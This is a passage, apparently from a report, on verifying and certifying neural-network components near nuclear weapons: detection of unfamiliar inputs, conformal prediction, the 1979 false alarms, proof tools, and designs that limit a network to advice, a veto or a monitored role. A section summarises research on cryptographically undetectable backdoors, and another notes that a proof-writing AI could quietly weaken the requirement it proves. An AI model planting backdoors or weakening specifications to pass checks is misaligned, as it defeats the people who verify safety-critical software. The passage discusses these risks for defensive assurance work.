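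Public records seldom show how often unusual inputs reach a nuclear system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, is an exception. It counts the conferences that duty officers at four command posts held to evaluate warning data. In 1979, they held 1,544 routine conferences, mostly about four a day, and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences, about 12 a day, and 69 about possible threats.

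These counts are only a rough guide to unfamiliar inputs, because they include conferences that officers called when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor. Even so, the rate of routine conferences nearly tripled within months in peacetime, so an estimate based on 1979 would soon have been far too low.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers cannot predict which unusual inputs a network will receive, they can try to detect them on arrival. Most detectors use numbers that the network already produces. Confidence-based methods flag an input if the network assigns a low probability to its top answer. Feature-based methods flag an input if the values inside the network, just before the final layer, are far from those that the training data produced.

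Both methods can fail on the fire alarm network. If sprinklers have cooled the vault from 115 degrees to 75 in a minute, A and B are both 0 and the final sum is −1.0, the same as in a vault at a steady 20 degrees. Every number these detectors use is the same for both vaults, so no threshold can separate them. A detector that used the raw readings could, because no training record is near 75 degrees with a fall of 40. That check is simple with two readings, but distances between raw images are much less meaningful.

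Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that using a classifier's features to detect unfamiliar inputs is generally flawed. A network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so an aeroplane's features may resemble those of a very typical dog. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested a feature-based detector on pictures of dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily.

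A model's confidence depends on more than how familiar the input is. It may be low for a picture that contains two familiar objects and high for a strange picture. Across 14 image models, detectors that used confidence to flag unfamiliar images missed more than 60 per cent of them on average when thresholds were set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images.

Those rates would modestly reduce the failure probability in the three-level example. Suppose that a detector flags 40 per cent of the far-off inputs and 5 per cent of the familiar ones, regardless of whether the network would have got them right, and that flagged inputs cause no failures. The overall failure probability then falls from about 0.0007 to 0.0005. In every 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 40 far-off ones and 4,950 familiar ones. People who had to respond to each flag would soon learn that flags rarely indicated a problem.

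Li, Lu and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Engineers can train the network to give low confidence on a collection of strange examples. This improved detection on most benchmarks, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered conditions.
- They can add an "anything else" category. A network that learned this category from cups and skyscrapers went on to recognise bottles and cans as strange, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled one of its familiar classes, porcupines.
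- They can measure how uncertain the training left the weights, for example by comparing several networks. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so in one experiment detection got worse with more data.
- Larger models with more training data did better, but the best one still had errors that no feature-based method could remove.

Another approach is to train a generative model, which estimates how probable an input is under the training data. But a model that describes the familiar data well can still be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In one of the group's experiments, detection improved as they deliberately made the model of the familiar data worse.

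A detector for unfamiliar inputs is still useful if the system can fall back to a safe state, as a weapon usually can when a network does not confirm a target. An early-warning network has no safe state to fall back to, because giving no warning and raising a false alarm are both dangerous. In either case, catching some unfamiliar inputs reduces the risk but does not show how much remains.

### What a detector can learn in principle

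Better engineering might fix some of these faults, but detection also has mathematical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues consider a learner that receives examples only of familiar data. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable level as the number of examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

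"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detecting inputs unlike the training data is not learnable if every combination of training and out-of-distribution sources is possible. Part of the reason is that the two sources can overlap, so the same input could come from either. But even without overlap, detection is not learnable for broad classes of detector.

The fire alarm records, for example, contain no cooled vaults. Cooled vaults may be a rare part of normal use that the records missed, or they may fall outside normal use. The records are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that learns from them produces the same detector, which must be wrong in one of the two.

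Detection becomes learnable under extra conditions. Fang and colleagues showed that, for standard fully connected networks and with no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The fire alarm has only 40,401 possible inputs, so for it this result is a practical assurance. Digital images are also finite in number, but the guarantee concerns what happens as the data grow without limit, and no data set could cover a meaningful share of all possible images. They also found that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), reaches similar results for a measure that does not depend on a threshold, and again advises against expecting one algorithm to work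 everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a less pessimistic conclusion than Fang and colleagues, although they also disprove one of their conjectures by showing that a lack of overlap alone is not enough. They distinguish uniform learning, in which engineers can work out in advance how many examples they need for a given error, from non-uniform learning, in which the algorithm eventually succeeds but no number of examples set in advance is enough for every case. Several problems that are impossible to learn uniformly can be learned non-uniformly.

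The difference is crucial for certification because a programme office has to know when it has collected enough data, and non-uniform learning provides no way to know this. Garov and Chaudhuri do obtain uniform learning if the familiar data lie within a region of known size and the unfamiliar data stay at least a fixed distance away. Engineers might defend those assumptions for snow or a damaged lens, but hardly for decoys, because an enemy would make them look as much like the real target as possible.

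Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data are more regular than the worst cases the theorems cover. This is plausible, and it means the theorems do not rule out a useful detector. But because of the theorems, a developer who claims a guarantee has to state which kinds of unfamiliar input it covers.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

In conformal prediction, the component gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works even if nobody can read the weights.

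Engineers first set aside n labelled examples that they did not use in training, called the calibration set. They give each example a score for how badly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. They then choose α, the rate at which they will accept a set that omits the correct answer:

```
k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up
threshold = the k-th smallest calibration score
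answer set = every label whose score is at or below the threshold
1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)
```

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) sets out this standard recipe. The upper limit holds if no two scores are equal.

With 99 calibration images and α at 0.1, k is 90. The true label of a new image also has a score, which makes 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct label is in the set.

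The proof requires no assumption about the network, but it requires exchangeability: every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input must be equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this requirement. The guarantee does not hold for out-of-distribution inputs, where engineers most want it, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate is difficult even when the inputs don't change. For an omission rate of one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, k exceeds n, and the set must include every possible label to keep the guarantee. A set containing both "target" and "not target" always includes the correct label, but it can't be used to tell which label is correct.

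Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs. *CLEAR* (2025) gives an example in which sets that contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time overall do so at most 70 per cent of the time in a sparsely populated region. If inputs from that region become more common, the overall figure falls. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can also fail when the only change is in how often each answer is correct. This is a severe limitation for missile warning, because a network calibrated on peacetime data could achieve perfect coverage on that data by answering "no attack" every time.

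Detecting a change in the inputs does not show how much that change degrades performance. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by more than 70 on three. Standard statistical tests detected a change in all eight, but the strength of the detected change had almost no relation to the loss of coverage.

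Lee found that a model's dependence on its single most important input was a better predictor of the drop in performance. This measure worked well for one family of models based on decision trees but correlated much less strongly with the drop for neural networks. So detecting inputs unlike the training data and predicting performance on them remain separate tasks, at least for the kind of component at issue here.

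Researchers have extended the guarantee to some changes in the inputs. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) can maintain coverage for a class of changes if engineers specify the class beforehand. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta derive lower limits on coverage for changes of bounded size. In their experiments on standard image collections, the method reduced the loss of coverage, but the answer sets grew.

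Defining a set of permitted changes resembles the way surety engineers handle abnormal environments, and it is probably the most promising use of conformal methods here. But engineers can measure the physical limits of a named accident, while the permitted changes are to probability distributions, and it would be hard to show that smoke over a real target falls within them.

### The false attack of November 1979

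An input can also be familiar and still be false. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning headquarters, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data were on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to establish that there was no attack.

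The data came from a simulation. The usual account, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody had been able to reproduce the failure.

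An out-of-distribution detector could not be expected to catch simulated attack data mistaken for real data. A warning network would have to learn what a large attack looks like from simulations, so a simulated attack would be among the attack inputs most similar to its training data. The network would correctly classify the data as showing an attack, with high confidence, but its report would be false because no attack was taking place.

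Two other false alarms from the same period were different. In one, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon's command centre telephoned a White House military aide at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 about a missile launch off the coast of Oregon. Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. This was a real object that resembled a missile, and a better detector might have recognised it as unusual.

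On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip put random 2s into messages that normally reported zero missiles. Within minutes, duty officers had in effect recognised an unfamiliar input and rejected it, partly because the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed from one command post to another.

They also checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles. Because that check does not depend on how the data look, it could expose even a realistic simulation, unless the simulated data had entered through the sensors themselves. Hart and Goldwater call the use of two kinds of sensor, one for the heat of a rocket motor and one for the missile's radar echo, a critical feature of the warning system. By the end of September 1980, NORAD had begun using a test facility with no electrical or physical connection to the live system.

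## Mathematical proof and inspection of trained networks

Testers can only sample a network's inputs, but a verification tool uses algebra to analyze every input in a chosen region at once, including inputs that nobody would think to try. Of the proposed kinds of evidence, this analysis comes closest to code review, which also covers untested inputs.

### How a tool proves or refutes a requirement

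An engineer gives a verification tool the network's weights, a region of inputs and a requirement on the output. The tool searches the region for an input that breaks the requirement. It finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

The fire alarm network has only two units, A and B, so the whole procedure fits on a page:

```
A =  0.11 × temperature + 0.06 × rise − 5.9    (if negative, use 0)
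B = −0.01 × temperature + 0.43 × rise − 3.1    (if negative, use 0)
sound the alarm if 1.3 × A + 0.9 × B − 1.0 is above 0
```

Suppose the alarm must always sound when the air has warmed by 11 to 100 degrees in a minute, at any temperature from −40 to 160. The tool first calculates the lowest and highest values each unit can take. Before negative values become 0, A lies between −9.64 and 17.7, and B between 0.03 and 40.3. A is lowest in the coldest vault and B in the hottest, so they cannot both take their lowest values at once. But the separate bounds still allow that combination, which would make the final sum 0.9 × 0.03 − 1.0, or about −0.97, and the alarm would not sound. The bounds are therefore too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement.

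The tool then splits the problem into cases. B is always positive in this region, so only A needs splitting:

```
A is 0:         temperature ≤ (5.9 − 0.06 × rise) / 0.11, at most 47.6
                B ≥ −0.01 × 47.6 + 0.43 × 11 − 3.1 = 1.15
                final sum ≥ 0.9 × 1.15 − 1.0 = 0.04
A is positive:  final sum = 0.134 × temperature + 0.465 × rise − 11.46
                lowest value in this case = 0.04 (at 47.6 degrees, rise 11)
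```

The sum is above 0 in both cases, so the requirement holds. The proof also covers fractions of a degree, which a test of every whole-degree reading would miss.

Now suppose the alarm must sound at every temperature from 61 to 160, whatever the rise. Splitting produces a case in which A and B are both 0 and the final sum is −1.0. A vault at 75 degrees that has cooled by 40 in a minute belongs to this case, so the tool returns it as a counterexample. The tool finds it even if nobody has thought of sprinklers, which is an advantage over review methods that depend on someone asking the right question.

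If the engineer limits the region to vaults that are not cooling, A is at least 0.81 and the final sum is at least 0.05, so the bounds alone give a proof. The sprinkler fault remains, but a manager who read only "proved: the alarm sounds from 61 degrees", without the definition of the region, would think it was gone.

### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was inconveniently large for certified aircraft hardware, and they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together took less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 units like A and B. It receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft,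 and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults between the tested points.

Splitting every unit in a network of 300 could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their tool avoids most of the splitting. It starts from a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, temporarily lets some units hold inconsistent values, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

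| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed limit | Proof for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proof for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proof for 42 networks in each version |
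| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proof for the one network checked |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample for the one network checked |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing in total. The check in the last row exposed a real fault, which simulations had also shown. The developers planned to fix it by retraining, which changes the weights, so the proofs for that network would have to be run again.

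The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable, and the requirement was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a network that had just advised a turn could reasonably keep advising it. A mistake like this in a requirement is easy to find when the tool produces a counterexample that an engineer can examine. But if a requirement is too weak, the tool reports a proof, and engineers have no reason to recheck the requirement.

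ACAS Xu also suits this method unusually well. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as ranges of numbers. The old lookup table gives the correct outputs.

### What verification tools can handle

The field has moved quickly since then. The annual VNN-COMP competition has compared verification tools since 2020, with its 2026 round scheduled for July in Lisbon. In the 2025 round, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries, some of which had originally taken days. A commercial engineering package from MathWorks has included a worked example using the same networks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, since its first 2026 release.

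Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems. A selection shows how the requirements change as networks grow:

| Network | Weights | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten turn-advice requirements |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in range, changes little, or moves in the right direction |
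| Two small image classifiers (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if any pixel changes by 1/255 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | The label stays the same under pixel changes of limited size |
| VGG-16, a standard image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels, or all 150,528, change slightly |

The requirements for ACAS Xu cover whole classes of encounters, while those for the image networks mostly cover small changes to single pictures. A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, too small to notice. Another set of problems concerns whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. The two vision transformers labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof that a label is stable around one picture gives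 little evidence about the next.

The table also lists the queries the organisers posed, and the tools did not answer all of them. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main group, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The people who proposed the problems had often removed the easy ones, so these results do not give a success rate for networks in general.

Verification tools can be wrong too. Of the seven that Kaulen and colleagues evaluated, three gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One, which does not claim to give guarantees, had 55 failures, and the other two had 5 and 2. For the first time, the organisers also found that some counterexamples broke the requirement on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. When they allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding differences, five tools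 had failures. Katz and colleagues had already warned that rounding in their own tool meant its proofs were not fully guaranteed.

Rounding is manageable for surety because the final verification already has to take place on production-equivalent hardware or a faithful simulation of it. A proof would have to describe that processor's arithmetic. Wrong verdicts are more troubling because a false proof looks like a true one. The usual solution is for the tool to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check each step. The competition's organisers call this a longer-term goal. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes the equivalent competition for ordinary programs, which already evaluates validators that check the verifiers' output.

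### Requirements that nobody can write down

When an engineer can state a requirement exactly, a checked proof is better evidence than a person reading code, because it covers every input in the specified region and does not depend on the reader's attention. The hard part is stating the requirement. To prove that a warning network recognises an attack, the engineer would have to define the region of all sensor readings that a real attack could produce, and no such definition exists.

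One partial solution is to let a second network define the region. In a set of problems from Stony Brook University, a generator draws a picture of the road with a vehicle at a given distance, and the network under test estimates the distance from the picture. The engineer joins the two networks and uses the tool to try to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The combined network has only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so the requirement has a physical meaning. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it does not apply to smoke if the generator never learned to draw it. Testers would still have to check by sampling whether the generator is realistic.

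Many surety requirements are prohibitions, which are easier to state. "Without the crew's consent, send no prearming message" fixes one input, leaves the others free and forbids one output. A tool could perhaps prove that a network of moderate size obeys this rule. However, proofs about networks are easiest to get where a designer least needs a network. Here, a single line of ordinary code after the network could block the message whenever consent is absent, and a reviewer could check that line in a minute.

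Proof is probably most useful for the requirements in between. Collins Aerospace, which proposed the networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, wants proofs that the estimate moves in the right direction when a sensor reading worsens. The rule that a hotter vault is never safer has the same form, and a tool would immediately find that the fire alarm violates it. A developer could collect dozens of such requirements, but proving them all would not show that the software does "nothing else", which cross-check analysis has to establish.

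### Reading the internals of a network

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, which might give reviewers something to read in place of source code. A good explanation of the fire alarm network might be "sound the alarm if the vault is hot or warming quickly", which is in effect the written rule.

The alarm has only 40,401 whole-degree inputs, so anyone can count how many the explanation covers. The network and the written rule agree on 37,547 of them, or 93 per cent. Of the 2,854 disagreements, 2,764 are hot vaults that are cooling, where the rule would sound the alarm but the network does not. An explanation can therefore be right about nearly all of a network's behaviour and still miss the fault that matters, and a reviewer who treated 93 per cent as a good score would be approving a network with the sprinkler fault.

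Coverage is much lower for large networks. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps inside one of its language models and reported a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though even these accounts captured only part of the computation. Methods have improved since, but code review requires an account of everything the component can do, and explaining half of the prompts would still leave most of the review undone.

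Interpretability looks more useful as a source of questions. A researcher who noticed that A contains 0.06 × rise would wonder what happens when the rise is negative, and could check with a verification tool, which would return a counterexample. The explanation need not be complete, because the conclusion depends on the proof or counterexample.

### Faults designed to escape inspection

Cross-check analysis must also exclude sabotage. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain training methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a saboteur can plant a hidden trigger that nobody can feasibly detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The saboteur only needs to control the random numbers that training uses, so verifiers who repeated the training with the developer's random starting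 values would reproduce the sabotage and find a perfect match.

The result does not cover every kind of network or tampering. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes cryptographic backdoors from the more common attack, in which a saboteur alters the training data. Verifiers could also defeat the attack behind this result by choosing the random numbers themselves. Still, inspecting finished weights cannot by itself rule out sabotage.

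### Using AI to produce code that people can review

These problems largely disappear if AI helps build the software but is not itself part of the weapon. For example, a language model might write the consent program in C. The verifiers would then review it like any other auto-generated code, which the Air Force manual says should be intelligible.

Engineers have dealt with untrusted code generators before. Denney and Fischer's *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* describes NASA's use of programs that turn design models into flight code. NASA had usually not qualified these generators, meaning nobody had shown that their output was always correct, so engineers still had to test and certify the code itself. Their *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* proposes attaching to each generated program a proof that it is safe,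 documents that explain it, and links between the two. This approach suits language models well, because nobody could qualify one as a generator, and qualification is unnecessary if every program it writes is fully checked.

The Department of the Air Force likewise does not require compilers or test software to be certified, though it asks for mature tools from reputable suppliers and may disqualify a tool based on threat intelligence.

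The rule on buying software tools would need rethinking. It requires developers to hide the purpose of the tools that turn source code into machine code when they buy them, for instance through "blind buys", so that a supplier cannot sabotage them for use on a nuclear weapon. On a strict reading, the rule does not apply to a language model, which writes the source code. But the model poses the same danger, which is harder to avoid because a developer who asks for a consent program has to describe it to the model. The developer would presumably have to run the model on isolated computers. The verifiers would also be unwise to rely on the same model, since it might overlook the flaws that it tends to write.

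AI models can now also write proofs about programs. A developer could ask for both a program and a proof that it never sends a prearming message without consent. A small checking program confirms each step, so no one needs to trust the model or know how it found the proof. People still have to read the statement being proved, because the model could weaken it. A model that failed to prove "the alarm sounds from 61 degrees" might succeed after adding "if the air is not cooling", and the checker would accept the proof.

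Tools for verifying ordinary programs are well suited to this work. The competition for these tools held its 15th round in 2026 and covers programs written in C. Because most weapon software is simple, this is probably the most promising use of AI near a Critical Signal.

The harder case is behaviour that only training can produce, though engineers can sometimes convert it into a readable form afterwards. One 2025 competition problem concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its proposers approximated the network with a set of simple linear formulas, and the tools had to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formulas' output. A developer with such a proof could replace the network with the formulas, which a reviewer can read.

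But the formulas take the aircraft's position and heading as inputs, whereas the network takes a picture. The proposers had to put a picture generator in front of the network to state the problem. The formulas therefore replace only the steering decision, which a programmer could have coded anyway, and something else still has to work out the position from the picture. Similarly, for a weapon that confirms its target by camera, engineers could turn the final decision into a few lines of reviewable code, but the part that recognises the terrain would remain a network.

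## Limiting the component to advice, vetoes or monitored functions

Even if nobody can understand how the network that recognises the terrain works, designers can limit what its output can do. They can connect the output only to a screen, to a circuit that can block a release but cannot cause one, or to a small conventional program that rejects any output beyond a set limit. Reviewers then certify the ordinary code and wiring around the network, assuming that the network may produce any output at all. They do not need to know how often the network is wrong, provided that every wrong output is blocked or does only tolerable harm.

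### Precedents in the Air Force manual

The Department of the Air Force already matches the depth of verification to the effects a component can have. For example, paragraph 3.1.5.6.2 of DAFMAN 91-119 exempts aircraft mission-planning software, whose output does not affect the weapon until an operator enters it.

Components that supply navigation data normally get the technical evaluation (NSATE). Paragraph 5.1.1.2.1 waives the evaluation if the data can only block a Critical Signal, such as a launch or release, and the system does not use the data to validate the target's location before it enables the fuze. The manual's next paragraph waives it if the system combines at least two independent sources that rely on different physical phenomena. The manual's example pairs radar with an inertial system, which calculates position from measured accelerations. The software that combines the two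 sources would most likely still need cross-check analysis.

The manual's distinction between a fire alarm that calls people (paragraph 5.1.1.4) and one that acts alone (paragraph 5.1.2.4) also applies to software that protects weapons from intruders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford researcher Lin (2025) suggests using software to recognise authorised people by the way they walk. This software would seem to need only the technical evaluation if a guard made the final decision at the door, but it would need cross-check analysis if it opened the door by itself and nothing else protected the weapons.

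Paragraph 7.3.4 describes a small device that sits between a complex processor and a critical function. The processor has to keep sending the device "keep alive" messages. If they stop for a set time, the device switches off all critical functions. Because the device has only one job, engineers can easily design it to meet the safety requirements, and they have less to prove about the reliability of the complex processor. The Air Force considers this a viable approach for prearm consent and for authorisation.

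These exemptions would help a network a great deal. A large network would fail the rules on traceability and functional breakdown, but those rules apply to software undergoing cross-check analysis or technical evaluation, and a component that needs neither appears to be exempt. However, the manual has no general rule excusing an unreadable component whose position is harmless. The programme office must record its reasons for omitting an evaluation, and the safety branch can disagree. To avoid cross-check analysis, the network would also need its own processor or a strictly separate partition.

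### One network in three positions

Suppose a bomber crew has an order to release a bomb on a target. The aircraft has an inertial navigation system, and a conventional program checks the aircraft's position before release. The aircraft also carries a camera and a network that compares the camera's picture of the ground with a stored map and reports where the aircraft is. Snow has fallen since the map was made, so the network may be wrong.

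In an advisory-only design, the network's only connection is a one-way link to a screen, which might show that, based on camera images, the aircraft is 4 km east of its planned position. The network's output cannot prearm or release the bomb, or change any data sent to it. A reviewer can confirm this by checking the wiring and the display program.

The crew can still act on a wrong report. They may abandon an ordered release or "correct" a good position by typing in a bad one. By the reasoning of the mission-planning exemption, that entry would count as human intent, so the network's error would enter the weapon system with a person's authority. The exemption requires that a person make the entry, but it does not require that they be able to check the numbers.

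**Veto-only.** Here the network can block the release but has no other effect:

```
release allowed = crew consent AND navigation check passed AND network does not object
```

Each of the three conditions is either true or false, so there are eight combinations, and only one allows a release. A reviewer can go through all eight without knowing anything about the network. If the network fails to object when it should, the release still depends on the crew and the conventional check, as it would in an aircraft without the camera. This holds only while the conventional check stays as strict as before. If designers later relax that check because the camera also looks for errors, a missed objection becomes a safety failure.

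Safing commands are Critical Signals, and software must give them priority over all other messages, so a network that vetoed by sending them would need cross-check analysis. A network that only withheld a permission might not need that analysis, but the safety branch could still decide that it helps to validate the target's location, which would rule out the exemption for blocking inputs.

**Independently monitored.** The aircraft's navigation uses the network's camera-based position unless an independent monitor rejects it. The monitor, a small program that engineers have verified in the usual way, compares that position with the inertial one. If flight tests show that the inertial system drifts by at most 1 km on such a mission (an invented figure), the monitor discards any camera-based position more than 1 km from the inertial one.

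```
true position      1 km west of the inertial position
network's report   1 km east of the inertial position
error if accepted  2 km
```

While the inertial system stays within its tested drift, the position error without the camera cannot exceed 1 km, and a bad network can raise that limit to 2 km at most. The monitor also relies on the inertial system, so if that system has failed and drifted by 4 km, the monitor will reject the network's report even when the report is correct.

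Read literally, the rule about two independent navigation sources might exempt this network from the technical evaluation, because a camera and an inertial system use different phenomena. The monitor and the program that combines the positions would go through cross-check analysis. The Air Force presumably wrote the rule for sensors with well-understood errors, so the safety branch might not extend it to a network.

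| Design | Aircraft on course, network reports a 4 km error | Aircraft 4 km off course, network reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only | The crew may abandon the release or enter a wrong position | The crew may stop looking for the fault |
| Veto-only | The system blocks an ordered release | The crew and the conventional check must catch the fault, as they would without the network |
| Independently monitored | The monitor discards the report, and navigation continues without the camera | The position stays wrong unless the conventional check catches it |

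The network cannot release a bomb without the crew's consent in any of these cases. The veto has the most serious effect on an ordered mission. A false veto would generally be acceptable under Air Force safety certification as a reliability problem, but it is unacceptable under the "always" half of always/never.

False vetoes could also affect many aircraft at once, because the bombers would carry identical copies of a frozen network and the same snowfall could stop every one of them. If each of 20 bombers instead had an independent 1 in 100 chance of a false veto, the chance that the vetoes stopped all 20 would be negligible. An enemy who learned which patterns on the ground trigger a veto could reproduce them. Designers could let the crew override the veto, but the network would then be advisory again, and reviewers would have to examine the override switch as closely as the consent switch.

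### What a monitor needs to check

The keep-alive device in the Air Force manual reacts only to a stopped processor, not to a wrong answer. A monitor for a learned component has to examine the answer, so it needs a limit that simple code can check. It also needs a safe response and enough time to carry it out. Aircraft designers use monitors of this kind.

How much protection the monitor gives depends on how many dangerous outputs break the limit. Call the chance of a dangerous output p, the share of those outputs that break the limit c, and the chance that the monitor misses one of them m:

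```
chance that a dangerous output gets through = p × ((1 − c) + c × m)
```

If p and m are both 1 in 1,000 and every dangerous output breaks the limit, the result is 1 in a million. If only 90 per cent of them do, it is about 1 in 10,000, and even a perfect monitor would hardly improve it. The share c is also hard to measure because it depends on which mistakes the network makes in real use, so estimating it involves all the difficulties of statistical testing.

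Designers can avoid this by setting the limit so that every output inside it is acceptable. If the mission can tolerate a position error of 2 km, no camera position that the monitor accepts is dangerous, so c is 1 by construction and designers do not need a failure rate for the network. But if the mission can tolerate only 500 metres, the 1 km limit is too loose, and the inertial system is not accurate enough to support a tighter one. The argument for the monitored design therefore depends on engineers having reliable knowledge of the task that does not come from the network.

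In the fire alarm example, an engineer could add a monitor, a line of code that sounds the alarm above 60 degrees whatever the network outputs. This would fix the sprinkler fault, because the vault is at 75 degrees, and the network could then only add alarms. But adding the rest of the written rule would make the network redundant. Monitors are most valuable where simple code can recognise an unacceptable answer but cannot find a good one.

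When no such limit exists, a developer might use a second network as the monitor, or let three networks vote. Both designs assume that the networks fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption on ordinary programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions did very well individually, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many as if failures had been independent, and on two inputs eight versions failed.

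Some students had made the same mistake in the same difficult place, such as comparing the cosines of two angles when rounding made the comparison unreliable. The experiment shows that nobody can assume versions are independent just because separate people wrote them. Its programmers were students, and it does not show that a second version is worthless. Networks trained on the same records have even more in common than those programs did.

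The Air Force's requirement that navigation use different phenomena is a better basis for a monitor than a second network is. Snow that confuses a camera has no effect on an inertial system. But if planners entered the wrong target, both systems can agree and still guide the aircraft to the wrong place.

### Lin's conditions for lower-risk uses

Not every function can fit inside such a boundary. Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky:

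1. The stakes are low and mistakes have minor consequences.
2. Companies are pursuing the same application, or a similar one, commercially.
3. People have enough time to review the output.
4. Someone can compare the output with a clear truth.
5. People and systems can carry on competently if the AI fails.
6. Some mechanism independent of the AI can recognise and limit the worst failures.

The third condition is what makes an advisory-only design more than a formality, and the sixth describes a monitor. Lin applies some of the conditions to particular tasks, preferring AI for maintenance over AI that recommends courses of action, and for selecting targets in advance over selecting them in real time. Applying all six to three functions gives a fuller comparison:

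| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Mission planning before a conflict | Attack warning |
|---|---|---|---|
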